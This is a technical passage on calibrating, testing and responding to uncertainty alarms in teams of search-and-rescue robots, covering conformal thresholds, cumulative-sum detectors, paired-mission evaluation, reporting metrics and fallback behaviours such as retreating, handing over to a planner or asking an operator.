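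Engineers can limit missed failures in the same way, but only if they have examples of failure. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) contrasts using familiar runs to calibrate the rate of false alarms with using unsafe samples to calibrate the rate of misses. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), the researchers collected runs in which a robot spilled something, found the action sequence that caused each spill, and set the threshold to miss at most a chosen share of comparable spills. A rescue team could do this with simulated collisions in smoke, but the limit on misses would not cover collisions caused by a faulty track.

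### Add up the excess

A threshold on the highest single score can miss a small but lasting fault, such as a loose track. A cumulative sum, like the one that tracks a teammate's odd moves, can catch it. In the standard form, which Mittag and colleagues trace to a 1954 paper by Page, the running total is

$$S(t) = \max(0,\; S(t-1) + u(t) - k)$$

$u(t)$ is the uncertainty score at time $t$, and $k$ is an allowance a little above the normal score. Scores above $k$ raise the total and scores below $k$ lower it, but never below zero. In the table, $k = 0.4$ and an alarm is raised when the total reaches 2.

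| Second | Score during a lasting change | Total | Score around a single bump | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 2.0 (alarm) | 0.2 | 0 |

The rule can also raise an alarm even if the score dips briefly. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9 don't include three in a row above 0.8, but they bring the total to 2.3 and trigger an alarm in the fifth second.

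Subtracting $k$ is essential. If robot A only added up its scores, a normal score of 0.2 per second would bring the total to 240 by the end of a mission, so the threshold would have to be at least 240. When smoke arrived in minute 10, the total would be 120, and at 0.9 per second it would take over two more minutes to reach the threshold. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* describes a similar weakness in a detector that adds up all past scores, which recognized failed runs mainly because they lasted longer than successful ones. Using only the latest score was fast but raised alarms in most successful runs. A sliding window over recent scores worked better than either method.

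The delay of a cumulative sum depends on how far the score rises above $k$. With an alarm at 2, a steady score of 0.9 takes 4 seconds to trigger it and a steady 0.5 takes 20. A steady 0.35 never triggers an alarm, even if it is well above normal. Raising the alarm level to 4 doubles the first two delays but prevents many false alarms. If scores can't exceed 1, an alarm at 2 needs at least four readings. A robot that moves one cell per second would travel 4.5 meters between the first high reading and the alarm, so it also needs a threshold for single scores when it is near a drop.

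A classical theorem relates the alarm level to the false-alarm rate, but it can be very misleading for robots. It applies to a version of the rule that replaces $u(t) - k$ with the logarithm of how much more probable the reading is after a change than before it. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) uses this version to monitor prediction errors. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, centered on 0.2 in familiar conditions and on 0.6 after a change. The logarithm is then

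$$\frac{0.6 - 0.2}{0.2^2}\,(u - 0.4) = 10\,(u - 0.4)$$

This is ten times the quantity in the table, so an alarm at 2 there corresponds to an alarm at 20 here. According to the theorem, as stated in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), an alarm level of $\log \gamma$ gives an average of at least $\gamma$ readings before a false alarm. For a level of 20, that is about 485 million readings, or more than 15 years for one robot. However, the classical theorem assumes independent readings, and one doorway that keeps the score at 0.9 for four seconds would trigger a false alarm on the first day. The calculation also requires the distribution of scores after the change, which a team can't know if nobody anticipated the change.

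Conformal prediction solves the first problem, because it works for the running total as well as for single scores. The engineers compute $S(t)$ throughout each of the 99 familiar missions, record the highest total that any robot reached in each mission, and use the 95th smallest of these values as the alarm threshold. If that is 3.2, a steady score of 0.9 triggers the alarm in the seventh second instead of the fourth. This threshold delays the alarm but limits false alarms to 5 percent of missions. The engineers should choose $k$ using other missions, because trying many values on these 99 and keeping the one with the best results would undermine the guarantee.

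Using different thresholds for different situations can shorten the delay in detecting a change. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compared a cumulative sum with a separate threshold for each operating mode to one with a single global threshold. The version with separate thresholds detected changes sooner at the same or lower false-alarm rates. Robot A could treat corridors and doorways as separate modes, so that only doorways need the high threshold.

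### How calibrated alarms have performed

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a threshold that changes during a task. They used some of the successful runs to calculate the average score at each moment. For each remaining successful run, they found the largest excess over that average, and they set the threshold high enough that 95 percent of these runs stayed below it throughout. This method is better suited to a robot that folds a towel in the same order every time than to a search robot, which may be anywhere in the block after five minutes.

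The researchers tested nine scores on simulated tasks, then tested all but one, which was too slow to compute, on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel or wiped up a spill. They measured accuracy as the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. The best score for each condition reached about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on the real robot. In simulation, thresholds from familiar runs still worked well after the researchers raised a camera by 10 centimeters in the middle of a run. On the real robot, a crumpled towel or one of a new color sometimes led to alarms in nearly all the successful runs. Some of these alarms may have been reasonable, because the robot was often slow or jerky even when it succeeded.

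The real-robot tests also had little data. Several used only 12 to 18 runs to set the height of the threshold, fewer than the 19 that a 5 percent limit requires. Xu and colleagues found that changing the limit between 1 and 10 percent had less effect on the real robot than in simulation, because with so few runs, several limits give the same threshold.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, measured how far two separately fine-tuned copies of a policy disagreed while turning random noise into actions. Some of their tests added harmless changes, such as fruit in the background. Their alarm stayed silent in 81 percent of successful runs, compared with 58 and 54 percent for two detectors that examined only observations. It did less well at catching failures. The average of its 81 percent rate and the share of failures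 it caught was 72 percent, which implies that it caught about 63 percent of failures.

| Alarm | Successful runs used for calibration | Intended limit on false alarms | Measured false alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER, constant threshold | 50 per simulated task, 10 per real task | 1 to 10% | 13% | 59% |
| FIPER, threshold that follows the task | The same | 1 to 10% | 16% | 72% |
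| Römer and colleagues | 20 per simulated task, 10 per real task | 10% | 19% | About 63% |
| Ward and colleagues | 7 | 15% | 12% | 95% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the alarms, but the first three raised more false alarms than intended, probably mainly because their tests included changed conditions, which the guarantee does not cover. FIPER's figures may be slightly too good, because its designers chose the window length that gave the best results on the tests they report. FIPER's most sensitive threshold, which caught 91 percent of failures, has no guarantee for whole runs because it treats each moment separately.

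The last row shows the best results but has the least data behind them. Ward and colleagues monitored a two-armed robot that a technician steered remotely to plug in cables. They tested on only seven familiar runs and nine failures, so a single false alarm changes the false-alarm rate by 14 percentage points. When they reshuffled the familiar runs 32 times, the rate had a standard deviation of 17 points.

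A second check after the alarm can reduce false alarms further. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) applies a conformal threshold and then has a vision-language model discard anomalies that look harmless. This step can only remove alarms, so any limit on false alarms still holds. However, the model may also discard a real warning.

Xu and colleagues also tried setting a new threshold on the real robot from successful runs under each changed condition. This reduced the excess alarms, but they had to know the condition in advance and collect 17 to 30 successful runs in it. Robots A, B and C will have no such runs when the aftershock hits, so their threshold has to come from familiar missions.

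## Test the alarm on changes it was not tuned for

Engineers can't tell from a threshold set on familiar missions whether the alarm will go off when smoke fills the block. To find out, they have to cause the change themselves at a known moment and watch the score. They need to design the test carefully, because several common shortcuts make a score look better at detecting change than it is.

### A test that an outsider could check

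For robots A, B and C, a reviewer from outside the team could supervise six steps:

1. Freeze the policies, the score and the threshold.
2. Write down what will count as success, such as an alarm within 10 seconds in 80 percent of smoky missions.
3. Choose several strengths for each change by measuring its effect on the robots, without looking at the score.
4. Run every mission twice with the same map and random seed, once with a single change and once without it.
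5. Repeat this on perhaps 20 maps with five seeds each, and vary the minute in which the change starts.
6. Test the held-back kinds of change last. If the engineers adjust the score after seeing these results, the next test needs new kinds.

To compare fifteen detectors, Mittag and colleagues raised each fault's strength step by step, measured how much it altered the data, and set five levels between about 20 and 100 percent of the largest effect. Of 54 combinations of task and fault, 15 failed this screening, some because a stronger setting had a weaker effect. Only four of the nine faults passed in all six tasks. The researchers had required six faults to do so, and they lowered the requirement before running any detector.

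Weak changes best show the differences between detectors. At the weakest level of change, the researchers' own detector, ACTI, had an AUROC of 0.92, against 0.83 for PEDM and 0.78 for DEXTER. At the stronger levels, its lead over the other detectors that predict the next state shrank to 0.01 or 0.02. A test with only dense smoke could therefore make very different alarms look equally good, a problem that Nasvytis and colleagues had already found in older benchmarks.

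The number of repetitions needed depends on the claim. If the alarm catches smoke in all 30 missions, its true miss rate could still be 10 percent, since an alarm that bad would get through 30 missions without a miss about 4 percent of the time. Running more missions reduces this uncertainty for one trained team. But a claim about the method requires training the team several times, because missions run with the same policies reflect the same learned behavior. This is why Mittag and colleagues counted each of their ten policies per task as a single observation.

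### Compare the same minute with and without the change

Scores can rise during a mission even if testers change nothing. By minute 15, the robots have finished the easy corridors and are working in awkward corners, where robot A's score might average 0.4 instead of 0.2. If testers compared minute 15 in smoke with minute 5 in clear air, they would mistake a rise caused by the corners for a response to the smoke. The paired mission lets them compare minute 15 in smoke with minute 15 in clear air.

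In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. One detector, based on how fast similar trajectories move apart, had an AUROC of 0.90 when they compared its scores before and after each change, but only 0.54 when they compared its scores after the change with those from the same moments in normal runs. It still had an AUROC of 0.81 when they labeled the last two thirds of normal runs as changed, although nothing had happened.

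The shortcut can also exaggerate the benefit of a new method. In a pilot study with one policy and no paired runs, giving a detector the robot's action seemed to raise AUROC by 0.09, but the gain was 0.01 with paired runs and ten policies.

Paired missions also expose bugs in the test. A change of strength zero should reproduce the normal mission exactly, and a change the robots cannot sense, such as the incident commander's decision to search stairwells first, should do the same. Any difference in the score would mean the simulator had leaked information to the robots.

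### Measure what the change did to the mission

The same pairs show how much harm a change did. Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, used a standard method from economics called difference-in-differences:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{changed}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{unchanged}}$$

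Suppose the rescue team finds five survivors in the first ten minutes and one more after smoke arrives. In the paired mission without smoke, it finds the same five and then three more. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute a drop of four to the smoke. The formula gives $(1-5)-(3-5) = -2$, because the number found drops by two even without smoke, as the remaining survivors are harder to find. With identical seeds, the "before" values cancel, so the effect is the difference between the two missions after the change.

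Fujimoto and colleagues compare their protocol to a car crash test. Trained agents played 100 games of each of several Atari titles, with ten random seeds. From the halfway point, the researchers altered the screen images in ways designed to mislead the network, while a control group with the same seeds played on with unaltered images. The researchers plotted both the effect over time and its running total, because two agents with the same average can change very differently over time.

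Stronger attacks generally did more damage. Under constant attack, agents trained with PPO usually did no better than those trained with A2C, another algorithm, even though PPO scores higher in undisturbed games. When the attacks came at random moments, PPO's forecast performance was usually higher than A2C's, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped in every game except Pong. Which algorithm looked more robust therefore depended on whether the attacks were constant or occasional.

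The study's team experiment is closer to rescue work. Five agents managed the energy use of buildings on a shared power network, and the researchers replaced some of them halfway through. The replacements came from another team of five that had trained separately and scored about as well. Swapping one or two agents made little difference, but swapping three lowered the score sharply. Replacing a single agent with an untrained one lowered it even more. The number of robots affected is therefore a poor guide to how serious a change is. The experiment seems to have used only one trained team of each kind, so the sharp drop at three agents may not occur with other teams.

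The method assumes that simulator runs with the same seed are identical, but missions in a real building never repeat exactly. On hardware, testers would have to average many missions with smoke and many without. The protocol also measures only performance, so testers need to record an uncertainty score in the same missions.

### Unfamiliar or harmful

Once testers know which changes did harm, they can check whether the alarm responds to harm or only to novelty. Suppose the engineers give robot A a camera and an alarm that sounds when images look unlike the training data. With an illustrative threshold of 0.5, four situations might look like this:

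| Situation | Unfamiliar to the camera? | Harmful? | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear corridor | No | No | 0.1 | No |
| Wall of a new color | Yes | No | 0.8 | Yes, needlessly |
| Tracks slipping on wet debris | No | Yes | 0.2 | No, a dangerous miss |
| Dense smoke | Yes | Yes | 0.9 | Yes |

Both unfamiliar situations score above both familiar ones, so the alarm's AUROC for detecting novelty is 1. Its AUROC for detecting harm is 0.75, because the harmful slip scores below the harmless new wall color. At the chosen threshold, the alarm sounds in half of the harmful situations and half of the harmless ones, which is no better than chance.

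*EqC* (2026), a study of robot learning, avoids this confusion by counting an alarm as correct only if the robot goes on to fail its task. By this standard, novelty detectors do poorly on real robots. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports results for five of them on a robot that completed 40 percent of its attempts. Their balanced accuracy (0.5 is guessing) was 0.54 to 0.64 on seen tasks and 0.55 to 0.70 on unseen ones.

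Judging alarms by outcome can be misleading because a robot can succeed by luck. The robot that Xu and colleagues tested usually failed to fold a crumpled towel, yet the alarms in its few successful runs count as false. It would be better for a rescue team to also record near misses, such as a robot stopping one cell from a drop.

### What each number hides

AUROC shows whether a score ranks changed moments above normal ones, but not whether the score ever crosses the threshold. For example, in one *OOD-RL-Bench* test, each run had 334 steps left after the change, and a run with no alarm counted as a delay of 334 steps.

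| Detector | Average AUROC | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.87 | 272 |
| Window statistics | 0.84 | 49 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.72 | 132 |
| Cumulative sum of the readings | 0.50 | 146 |

PEDM ranked best but raised its alarms last. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out familiar data, while most of the other detectors used a lower cutoff. The later comparison gave PEDM the same kind of threshold as the other detectors, and its average delay was 12.5 steps. The faults were also different, but the change in threshold probably accounts for much of the drop from 272 steps.

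A short delay can be just as misleading. In the later comparison, about 5 percent of normal steps triggered an alarm. An alarm that went off at random on 5 percent of steps would "detect" any change after about 20 steps on average, so an average delay of 12.5 steps is less impressive than it sounds. Real false alarms come in clusters, which makes the exact comparison harder, but testers can measure the same delay in the paired missions where nothing changed.

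Average delays can also obscure how often the alarm fails. Suppose smoke arrives with 600 seconds left in each mission, and the alarm sounds after 5 seconds in half of the missions and never in the other half. The average delay is 5 seconds if testers leave out the misses and about 300 if they count each miss as 600. Neither average shows that the alarm missed the smoke in half of the missions. It is clearer to report that the alarm sounded within 10 seconds in 50 percent of missions.

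A monitor with a high AUROC can also raise frequent false alarms. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a simple monitor on the internal features of a robot policy. A black rectangle over part of the camera image cut the policy's success rate from 57 to 17 percent. Within failed runs, the monitor separated the steps just before failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.97. But with normal images it raised an average of 3.3 warnings per run, even though the researchers had set its threshold on those runs. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since the policy often fails with normal images too.

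The AUROC of 0.97 was also optimistic, because training and test runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, and the monitor could have learned to recognize them. When the researchers shifted the image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 0.69. In a third test they altered the colors, and the policy did not fail in any of 100 runs, so the monitor had no failures to predict. A team that tested only harmless changes could report that the alarm stayed quiet without learning whether it can detect failures.

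### Credit for recovering

Some teams get worse after a change and then recover. Wibowo and colleagues propose a shift adaptation score for controllers that keep learning. It first puts performance on a scale from 0 to 1 and then combines four quantities:

$$\text{SAS} = \frac{\sqrt{Z_{\text{final}}\, Z_{\text{end}}}}{1 + \frac{T}{H}(1 - G)(1 - Z_{\text{end}})}$$

$Z_{\text{end}}$ is performance at the end of the observation period and $G$ is the gain since its lowest point. $T/H$ is the share of the period that passed before performance reached a chosen target, and it equals 1 if the team never got there. $Z_{\text{final}}$ adjusts the average after the change, $Z_{\text{post}}$, toward the average before it, $Z_{\text{pre}}$:

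$$Z_{\text{final}} = Z_{\text{post}} + \frac{1 - Z_{\text{post}}}{2 - Z_{\text{post}}}\,(Z_{\text{pre}} - Z_{\text{post}})$$

For example, a team performs at 0.90 before a change. After the change, its performance falls to 0.40, averages 0.60 and ends at 0.80. With a target of 0.90, which the team never reaches again, $Z_{\text{final}}$ is 0.69 and the score is 0.66.

The adaptation score gives weight to a controller's final success rate. In the researchers' grid world, DQN averaged 87 percent success after they rounded its outputs and 80 percent after obstacles began to move. But it ended at 77 percent with rounded outputs and 91 percent with moving obstacles, so its adaptation score was lower with rounded outputs (0.76) than with moving obstacles (0.84).

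Oddly, the formula can give a lower score to a team that loses less performance. If the team in the example had started at 0.70 instead of 0.90 and then performed in exactly the same way, its score would have been 0.63. This is a good reason to report the separate quantities next to the score, as Wibowo and colleagues recommend.

Robots A, B and C do not learn during a mission, so the immediate drop matters more for them. Wibowo and colleagues report it separately, as the difference between the last measurement before the change and the first one after it. In their experiment it never exceeded 0.02, even when the robot's view was shifted and DQN's average success later fell from 96 to 44 percent. Each measurement averaged the last 50 attempts, so one attempt could change it by at most 0.02. Testers should therefore calculate the immediate drop from unsmoothed results. The adaptation score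 is still useful for a fixed controller if the smoke clears or a backup behavior takes over, because the team can then recover without learning.

### Simulated smoke and real smoke

A simulator provides exact pairs of missions, but its smoke, rubble and radio failures may not behave like real ones. It simulates smoke by halving the sensor range, which immediately removes everything beyond two cells. Real smoke drifts and thins, and it can scatter the signal into false readings. Simulated rubble either blocks a cell or leaves it open, while real rubble can also tilt a robot or slide under its tracks. C's simulated radio stops completely in minute 14, but a real one may lose every third message and deliver others late.

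Real conditions may be easier or harder to detect than the changes used to tune the alarm. The alarm may detect real smoke from scattered readings, but smoke that thickens slowly could delay it. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.93 when movements suddenly became larger and 0.87 when they grew to the same size over 200 steps. *OOD-RL-Bench* lists among its limitations that it leaves out real sensor noise, worn hardware and several faults at once.

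Xu and colleagues' best accuracy was about the same on the real robot as in simulation. This is encouraging, but the tasks were different, so it does not show that a simulated test predicts the result of the matching real one. The crumpled towel also had an unfamiliar blue spatula next to it, so it is impossible to tell whether the crumpling or the spatula raised the score.

A rescue team's engineers could check their simulator by driving robot A along one corridor 20 times, ten of them with a smoke machine running, and then reproducing the route in the simulator. If simulated smoke raises the score from 0.2 to 0.7 but real smoke raises it only to 0.4, an alarm set at 0.5 would sound in simulated smoke but not in real smoke. The same approach works for wet debris and for a radio with a damaged antenna.

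### What a claim has to report

Anyone who claims that a controller "knows when it is out of its depth" should report:

- the exact versions of the policy, score and threshold, and when the engineers froze them;
- every change they tested, with its strengths and timing, including changes they tried and dropped;
- which kinds of change they had never used for tuning;
- the number of maps, seeds, missions and separately trained teams, and how much results varied between them;
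- AUROC against the same moments in normal missions;
- false alarms per mission for the whole team;
- the share of changes that the alarm caught before a stated deadline, counting the misses;
- how much each change harmed the mission, with separate results for harmful and harmless changes;
- how well the score predicts failure in familiar conditions;
- how an alarm that sounds equally often at random would have done;
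- which results come from hardware.

The engineers should then claim only what they tested. For the three robots, an illustrative claim might read: "In simulation, smoke that halved the sensor range set off the alarm within 10 seconds in 83 of 100 missions. The alarm went off in 4 of the 100 paired missions without smoke."

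## Decide what the robots do when uncertainty is high

An alarm that sounds within 10 seconds of smoke arriving is useful only if the robot then does something better than carry on. Engineers have to choose that response before the mission, because a robot in smoke may have no radio link and only seconds to act. The options below run roughly from least to most resource-intensive, and any of them can make the situation worse.

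| Response | What it needs | When it makes matters worse |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down or look again | Readings whose errors vary | The danger is spreading, or every reading has the same error |
| Take the most cautious action | A way to rank moves by danger | A halted robot blocks a corridor, or a hovering drone drains its battery |
| Hand over to a simpler planner | A planner tested in similar conditions | The planner relies on the same bad readings |
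| Redistribute the search area | Radio contact and a shared map | A healthy robot enters the hazard that stopped the first one |
| Ask the operator | A working link and a free operator | The robot waits while the operator is busy elsewhere |
| Withdraw | A passable route and enough charge | The way back is more dangerous than staying |
| Retrain | Data from the new conditions, and time | The new policy does worse in the old conditions |

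### Is a check worth five minutes?

A response pays when the loss it prevents, on average, exceeds its own cost. If it lowers the chance of losing a robot by $\Delta p$, the loss would cost $L$ and the response costs $C$, the rule is

$$\Delta p \times L > C$$

Suppose the team would lose 60 minutes of search time if it lost robot A, counting later missions, and a check, such as driving slowly around debris to scan it from the other side, takes 5 minutes. The check is worthwhile when the chance of loss it would prevent exceeds 5/60, or about 8 percent. If the check reveals only half of the dangers, the total chance of loss has to exceed 17 percent. The threshold for a perfect check also rises to 17 percent if robot B has to wait behind A in a corridor, because the team then loses 10 minutes.

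A survivor's condition can move the answer in either direction. Suppose A has located someone beyond the debris whom no other robot can reach, and the incident commander values that rescue as highly as 600 minutes of search. If a check would remove the danger completely, the thresholds are:

| Survivor beyond the debris | Check if the chance of loss exceeds |
|---|---|
| None located | 8.3% |
| Can safely wait five minutes | 0.8% |
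| Loses 10 percentage points of survival chance in five minutes | 9.8% |
| Cannot survive a five-minute delay | 92% |

When the survivor can wait, checking protects both the rescue and the robot, so even a 1 percent risk of losing the robot justifies it. If the survivor cannot wait, driving on is worth $600(1-p) - 60p$, where $p$ is the chance of losing the robot, and checking is worth −5, so robot A should drive on unless it would almost certainly be lost.

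The rule requires the probability of losing a robot, but an uncertainty score of 0.8 does not mean an 80 percent chance of loss. Engineers can estimate the probability by letting simulated robots continue after an alarm and counting how many fail to return. If 6 of 50 fail to return, the estimate is 12 percent, which favors a check, but the true figure could plausibly be from 6 to 24 percent. False alarms also take time, since four or five needless checks per mission would use at least a third of the team's 60 robot-minutes.

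### Look again or back away

Another reading takes a second or two, and averaging four readings halves their random error. But dust on the sensor distorts all four alike, so the robot should also move a little and look from another angle.

*PA-SaR* (Dimša, Grouev and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated search robot that waits beside a survivor because the only way past is one cell wide and the ground might push the robot sideways. Each scan raises its confidence in the nearby cells. After a few steps, its planner no longer predicts a push, and the robot drives through. However, the simulator assumes that higher confidence makes a push less likely, so the example does not show that scanning longer would make a real robot safer.

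If looking again does not help, the robot can retreat the way it came. *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) tested this on a four-legged Spot robot that navigates by camera. When the software flags an image as unfamiliar, it finds the part that contributed most to that result. If that part is on the left or right, the robot turns away from it. Otherwise, the robot replays its recent movements in reverse. After a set number of failed attempts, it halts and requests help.

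The researchers ran 20 trials for each kind of failure. The robot responded correctly in all the trials with blacked-out cameras, where the right response was to request help, and in 95 percent of those with a dead end. It escaped from clutter in 75 percent of trials and responded correctly to people or objects suddenly close by in 85 percent. A version that chose its recovery moves at random succeeded in only 55 percent of trials for each of these last two failures, so locating the problem matters as well as detecting it. In some clutter trials, the software highlighted the wrong part of the image and steered the robot back into the clutter.

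An earlier method, from *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* (Maguire, Ketz and colleagues, 2021), steered a simulated car back toward familiar observations without any prepared recovery moves. It used an autoencoder trained on empty streets and extrapolated the autoencoder's reconstruction error seven frames ahead. If the predicted error exceeded a threshold, the method took over the throttle, brake and steering for 30 frames. It tried an action, measured how fast the error rose, and used a statistical model of the results to choose the next action. It explored for about five frames and then concentrated on the actions that had worked best.

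At 20 kilometers per hour, the car avoided 71 percent of collisions with nine unfamiliar obstacles. Random actions avoided 24 percent, and doing nothing avoided none. The results don't include a comparison with hard braking, which might well have done better. The car typically detected an obstacle 8 meters away, and at a deceleration of 7 meters per second squared it would stop in about 2.2 meters.

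Familiar observations are also not always safe. In some runs, the car turned until the obstacle left its view, and the error dropped sharply. That worked on a road with a free lane beside it. A rescue robot that turned away from smoke would also get familiar readings again, but it would leave the smoky rooms unsearched. Trying out actions near a drop could destroy the robot.

### What caution costs

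A robot can keep working but choose safer moves. In work by Lütjens and colleagues, a vehicle did this by avoiding headings on which its networks disagreed. But too much caution can stop the search. Dimša and colleagues compared three model-predictive planners, which simulate several moves ahead, take the first move of the best sequence and then plan again. A single robot had 300 steps to find 12 survivors on each of 500 maps, where unstable ground could push it into a neighboring cell.

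| Planner | Found everyone | Found everyone without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores possible pushes | 97.2% | 50.2% |
| Keeps a one-cell margin everywhere | 35.0% | 34.4% |
| Keeps the margin only where a push seems possible | 81.6% | 81.2% |

The planner that applied a margin everywhere avoided narrow passages that it could have used safely. It also entered or stayed in burning cells more often than the planner that ignored pushes. Dimša and colleagues suggest, but did not verify, that this happened because the planner ruled out the escape move when the robot's cell caught fire, since a push might return the robot to the flames, and so the robot waited in the fire.

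*Act as You Learn* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner, ADA-MCTS, designed to be cautious only temporarily. The planner learns that conditions have changed but not how, so at first it assumes the worst outcome of each move. As it collects data and its epistemic uncertainty falls, it starts to plan with the outcomes it now expects, unless those remain very random. The researchers tested it on small grids where a move originally went in the intended direction 70 percent of the time. They then changed that figure and compared ADA-MCTS with two planners that kept a model of the old conditions.

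| Grid and new chance of moving as intended | Ordinary planning | Always assuming the worst | ADA-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff edge, 40% | −0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Cliff edge, 100% | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Bridge, 40% | −0.71 | −0.68 | −0.64 |
| Bridge, 100% | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The numbers are average rewards, with later rewards counting less. The planner that was always cautious earned nothing once the ground had become perfectly reliable, while the ordinary planner did badly at the cliff when the ground became more slippery. On the bridge, where every route carried some danger, caution brought no clear advantage. ADA-MCTS updates its model between attempts, so it can learn from a fall and start again, but a rescue robot that falls cannot try again.

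### Hand over to a simpler planner

Several systems switch controllers when an uncertainty score crosses a threshold. *SAFE-CHEM* (2026), which automates chemistry experiments, switches a robot to a rule-based controller when an ensemble's uncertainty is high. *SEVI* (2026) uses a recovery policy when either the predicted risk or the epistemic uncertainty of a proposed action is too high, and returns control when later proposals pass both tests.

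Krupani, Bryant and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a switch between controllers in *Uncertainty Uses in Reinforcement Learning Both Training and Deployment*, using a simulated aircraft that had to slip past a detector. When uncertainty rose above a threshold, a simple rule took over from the learned policy and steered the aircraft toward lower uncertainty, and then the learned policy resumed. The researchers, who work for the drone manufacturer General Atomics, also suggest notifying the operator. They show one flight path but no success rates, and the demonstration used aleatoric instead of epistemic uncertainty.

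Engineers can set the switching threshold using cases where the learned controller does badly. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) does this for power grids. It compares the controller with a reference policy on held-out states, collects the states where the controller does much worse, and sets the threshold low enough for the fallback to take over in a chosen share of them. If the engineers accept missing 5 percent of these states, the fallback takes over in the other 95 percent, though it may also take over in many states where the controller does well.

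A score that hovers around the threshold can make control switch back and forth. *PROOF* (2026) addresses the risk that this switching disturbs the policy. It is a controller for legged robots that falls back to walking without vision when its camera features look unreliable. A common remedy is to use two thresholds. Robot A could switch to its fallback at 0.8 and return only after the score has stayed below 0.5 for five seconds.

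A robot may also fail to return to its normal policy after a fallback. *DUGM-R* (2026) trains a recovery policy for indoor navigation to move away from likely collisions. Because the robot might end up somewhere safe from which it cannot finish the task, the training also penalizes failed returns to the normal policy. A fallback may also pursue a narrower goal. In a toy task in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026), the fallback reliably drives to the exit but ignores a valuable moving treasure on the way. A rescue planner designed only to reach the exit would likewise pass survivors.

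### Check the move instead of the policy's confidence

PA-SaR checks the move proposed by its learned search controller and, if the move fails, switches to a model-predictive planner that keeps a margin everywhere. To pass, the destination must be open, free of survivors and fire, and on sufficiently stable ground according to the robot's own map. Any neighboring cell that a push could move the robot into must also be free of survivors and fire and stable enough. The check does not use the policy's uncertainty, so a move can pass or fail regardless of how certain the policy is.

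Dimša and colleagues also tested a version that switches permanently to the planner after the robot goes 40 steps without observing a new cell. A single robot had 500 steps to find six survivors on each of 250 maps. Each map was 20 by 20 cells, with wide corridors and two fires at the start. Harm in the table means collisions plus random damage from unstable ground.

| Controller | Found everyone | Collisions per run | Harm per run | Time per decision |
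|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that ignores pushes | 94% | 0.2 | 6.5 | 274 ms |
| Planner with a margin everywhere | 36% | 0 | 11.9 | 129 ms |
| Learned policy alone | 43% | 117.7 | 175.8 | 12 ms |
| Learned policy with the check | 30% | 0 | 12.0 | 40 ms |
| The same, with permanent handover | 40% | 0 | 12.1 | 53 ms |

The check eliminated collisions with obstacles and survivors and reduced harm by 93 percent. It replaced about 37 percent of the policy's moves. With permanent handover, the fallback planner supplied about 65 percent of all moves. The learned policy's 43 percent probably overstates its performance, because the simulator blocks a collision without damaging the robot, and few real robots could survive 118 collisions.

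The simple planner, which used no learned policy, searched best. The wide corridors may have favored it, and on the narrower maps it collided in almost half of its runs. But robots A, B and C decide once per second, so even 274 milliseconds would be fast enough. Before building a switch, their engineers should test whether a planner could do the whole job.

### Divide the search again

If robot A has to stay out of a smoky corridor, robot B can take over some of A's other cells. Dimša and colleagues simulated teams of four planner-controlled robots with a central supervisor that assigns search areas according to distance and overlap. The supervisor re-evaluates the assignments after enough robots have met, found a path blocked or stopped adding new cells to the map. An engineer could add an uncertainty alarm to these triggers, though the simulated system didn't have one.

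Across 216 maps, supervised teams found all surviving victims in 91.7 percent of runs. Teams that only shared a map did so in 75.9 percent, and teams that shared nothing in 50.5 percent. These results assume that every robot can communicate with the supervisor. In minute 14, robot C is silent, so A and B could waste time searching cells that C is still covering, or leave cells unsearched because they wrongly assume C is covering them.

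In a mixed team where only one robot could lead survivors out, the supervised version explored faster but rescued fewer people, 2.21 per run compared with 2.83 without supervision.

### Ask the operator

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* describes a policy that bases help requests on whether the robot is likely to make progress alone and whether a person's help is likely to improve matters. Twenty people each supervised a Spot robot for three 10-minute sessions while also checking objects it had detected. One session had no alerts. In another, a fixed rule raised an alert when the robot barely moved for 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

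| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square meters) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Seconds until the robot recovered | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |

Workload was lower with alerts than without, probably because people no longer had to watch the robot constantly. Trust and recovery time did not differ significantly between the sessions.

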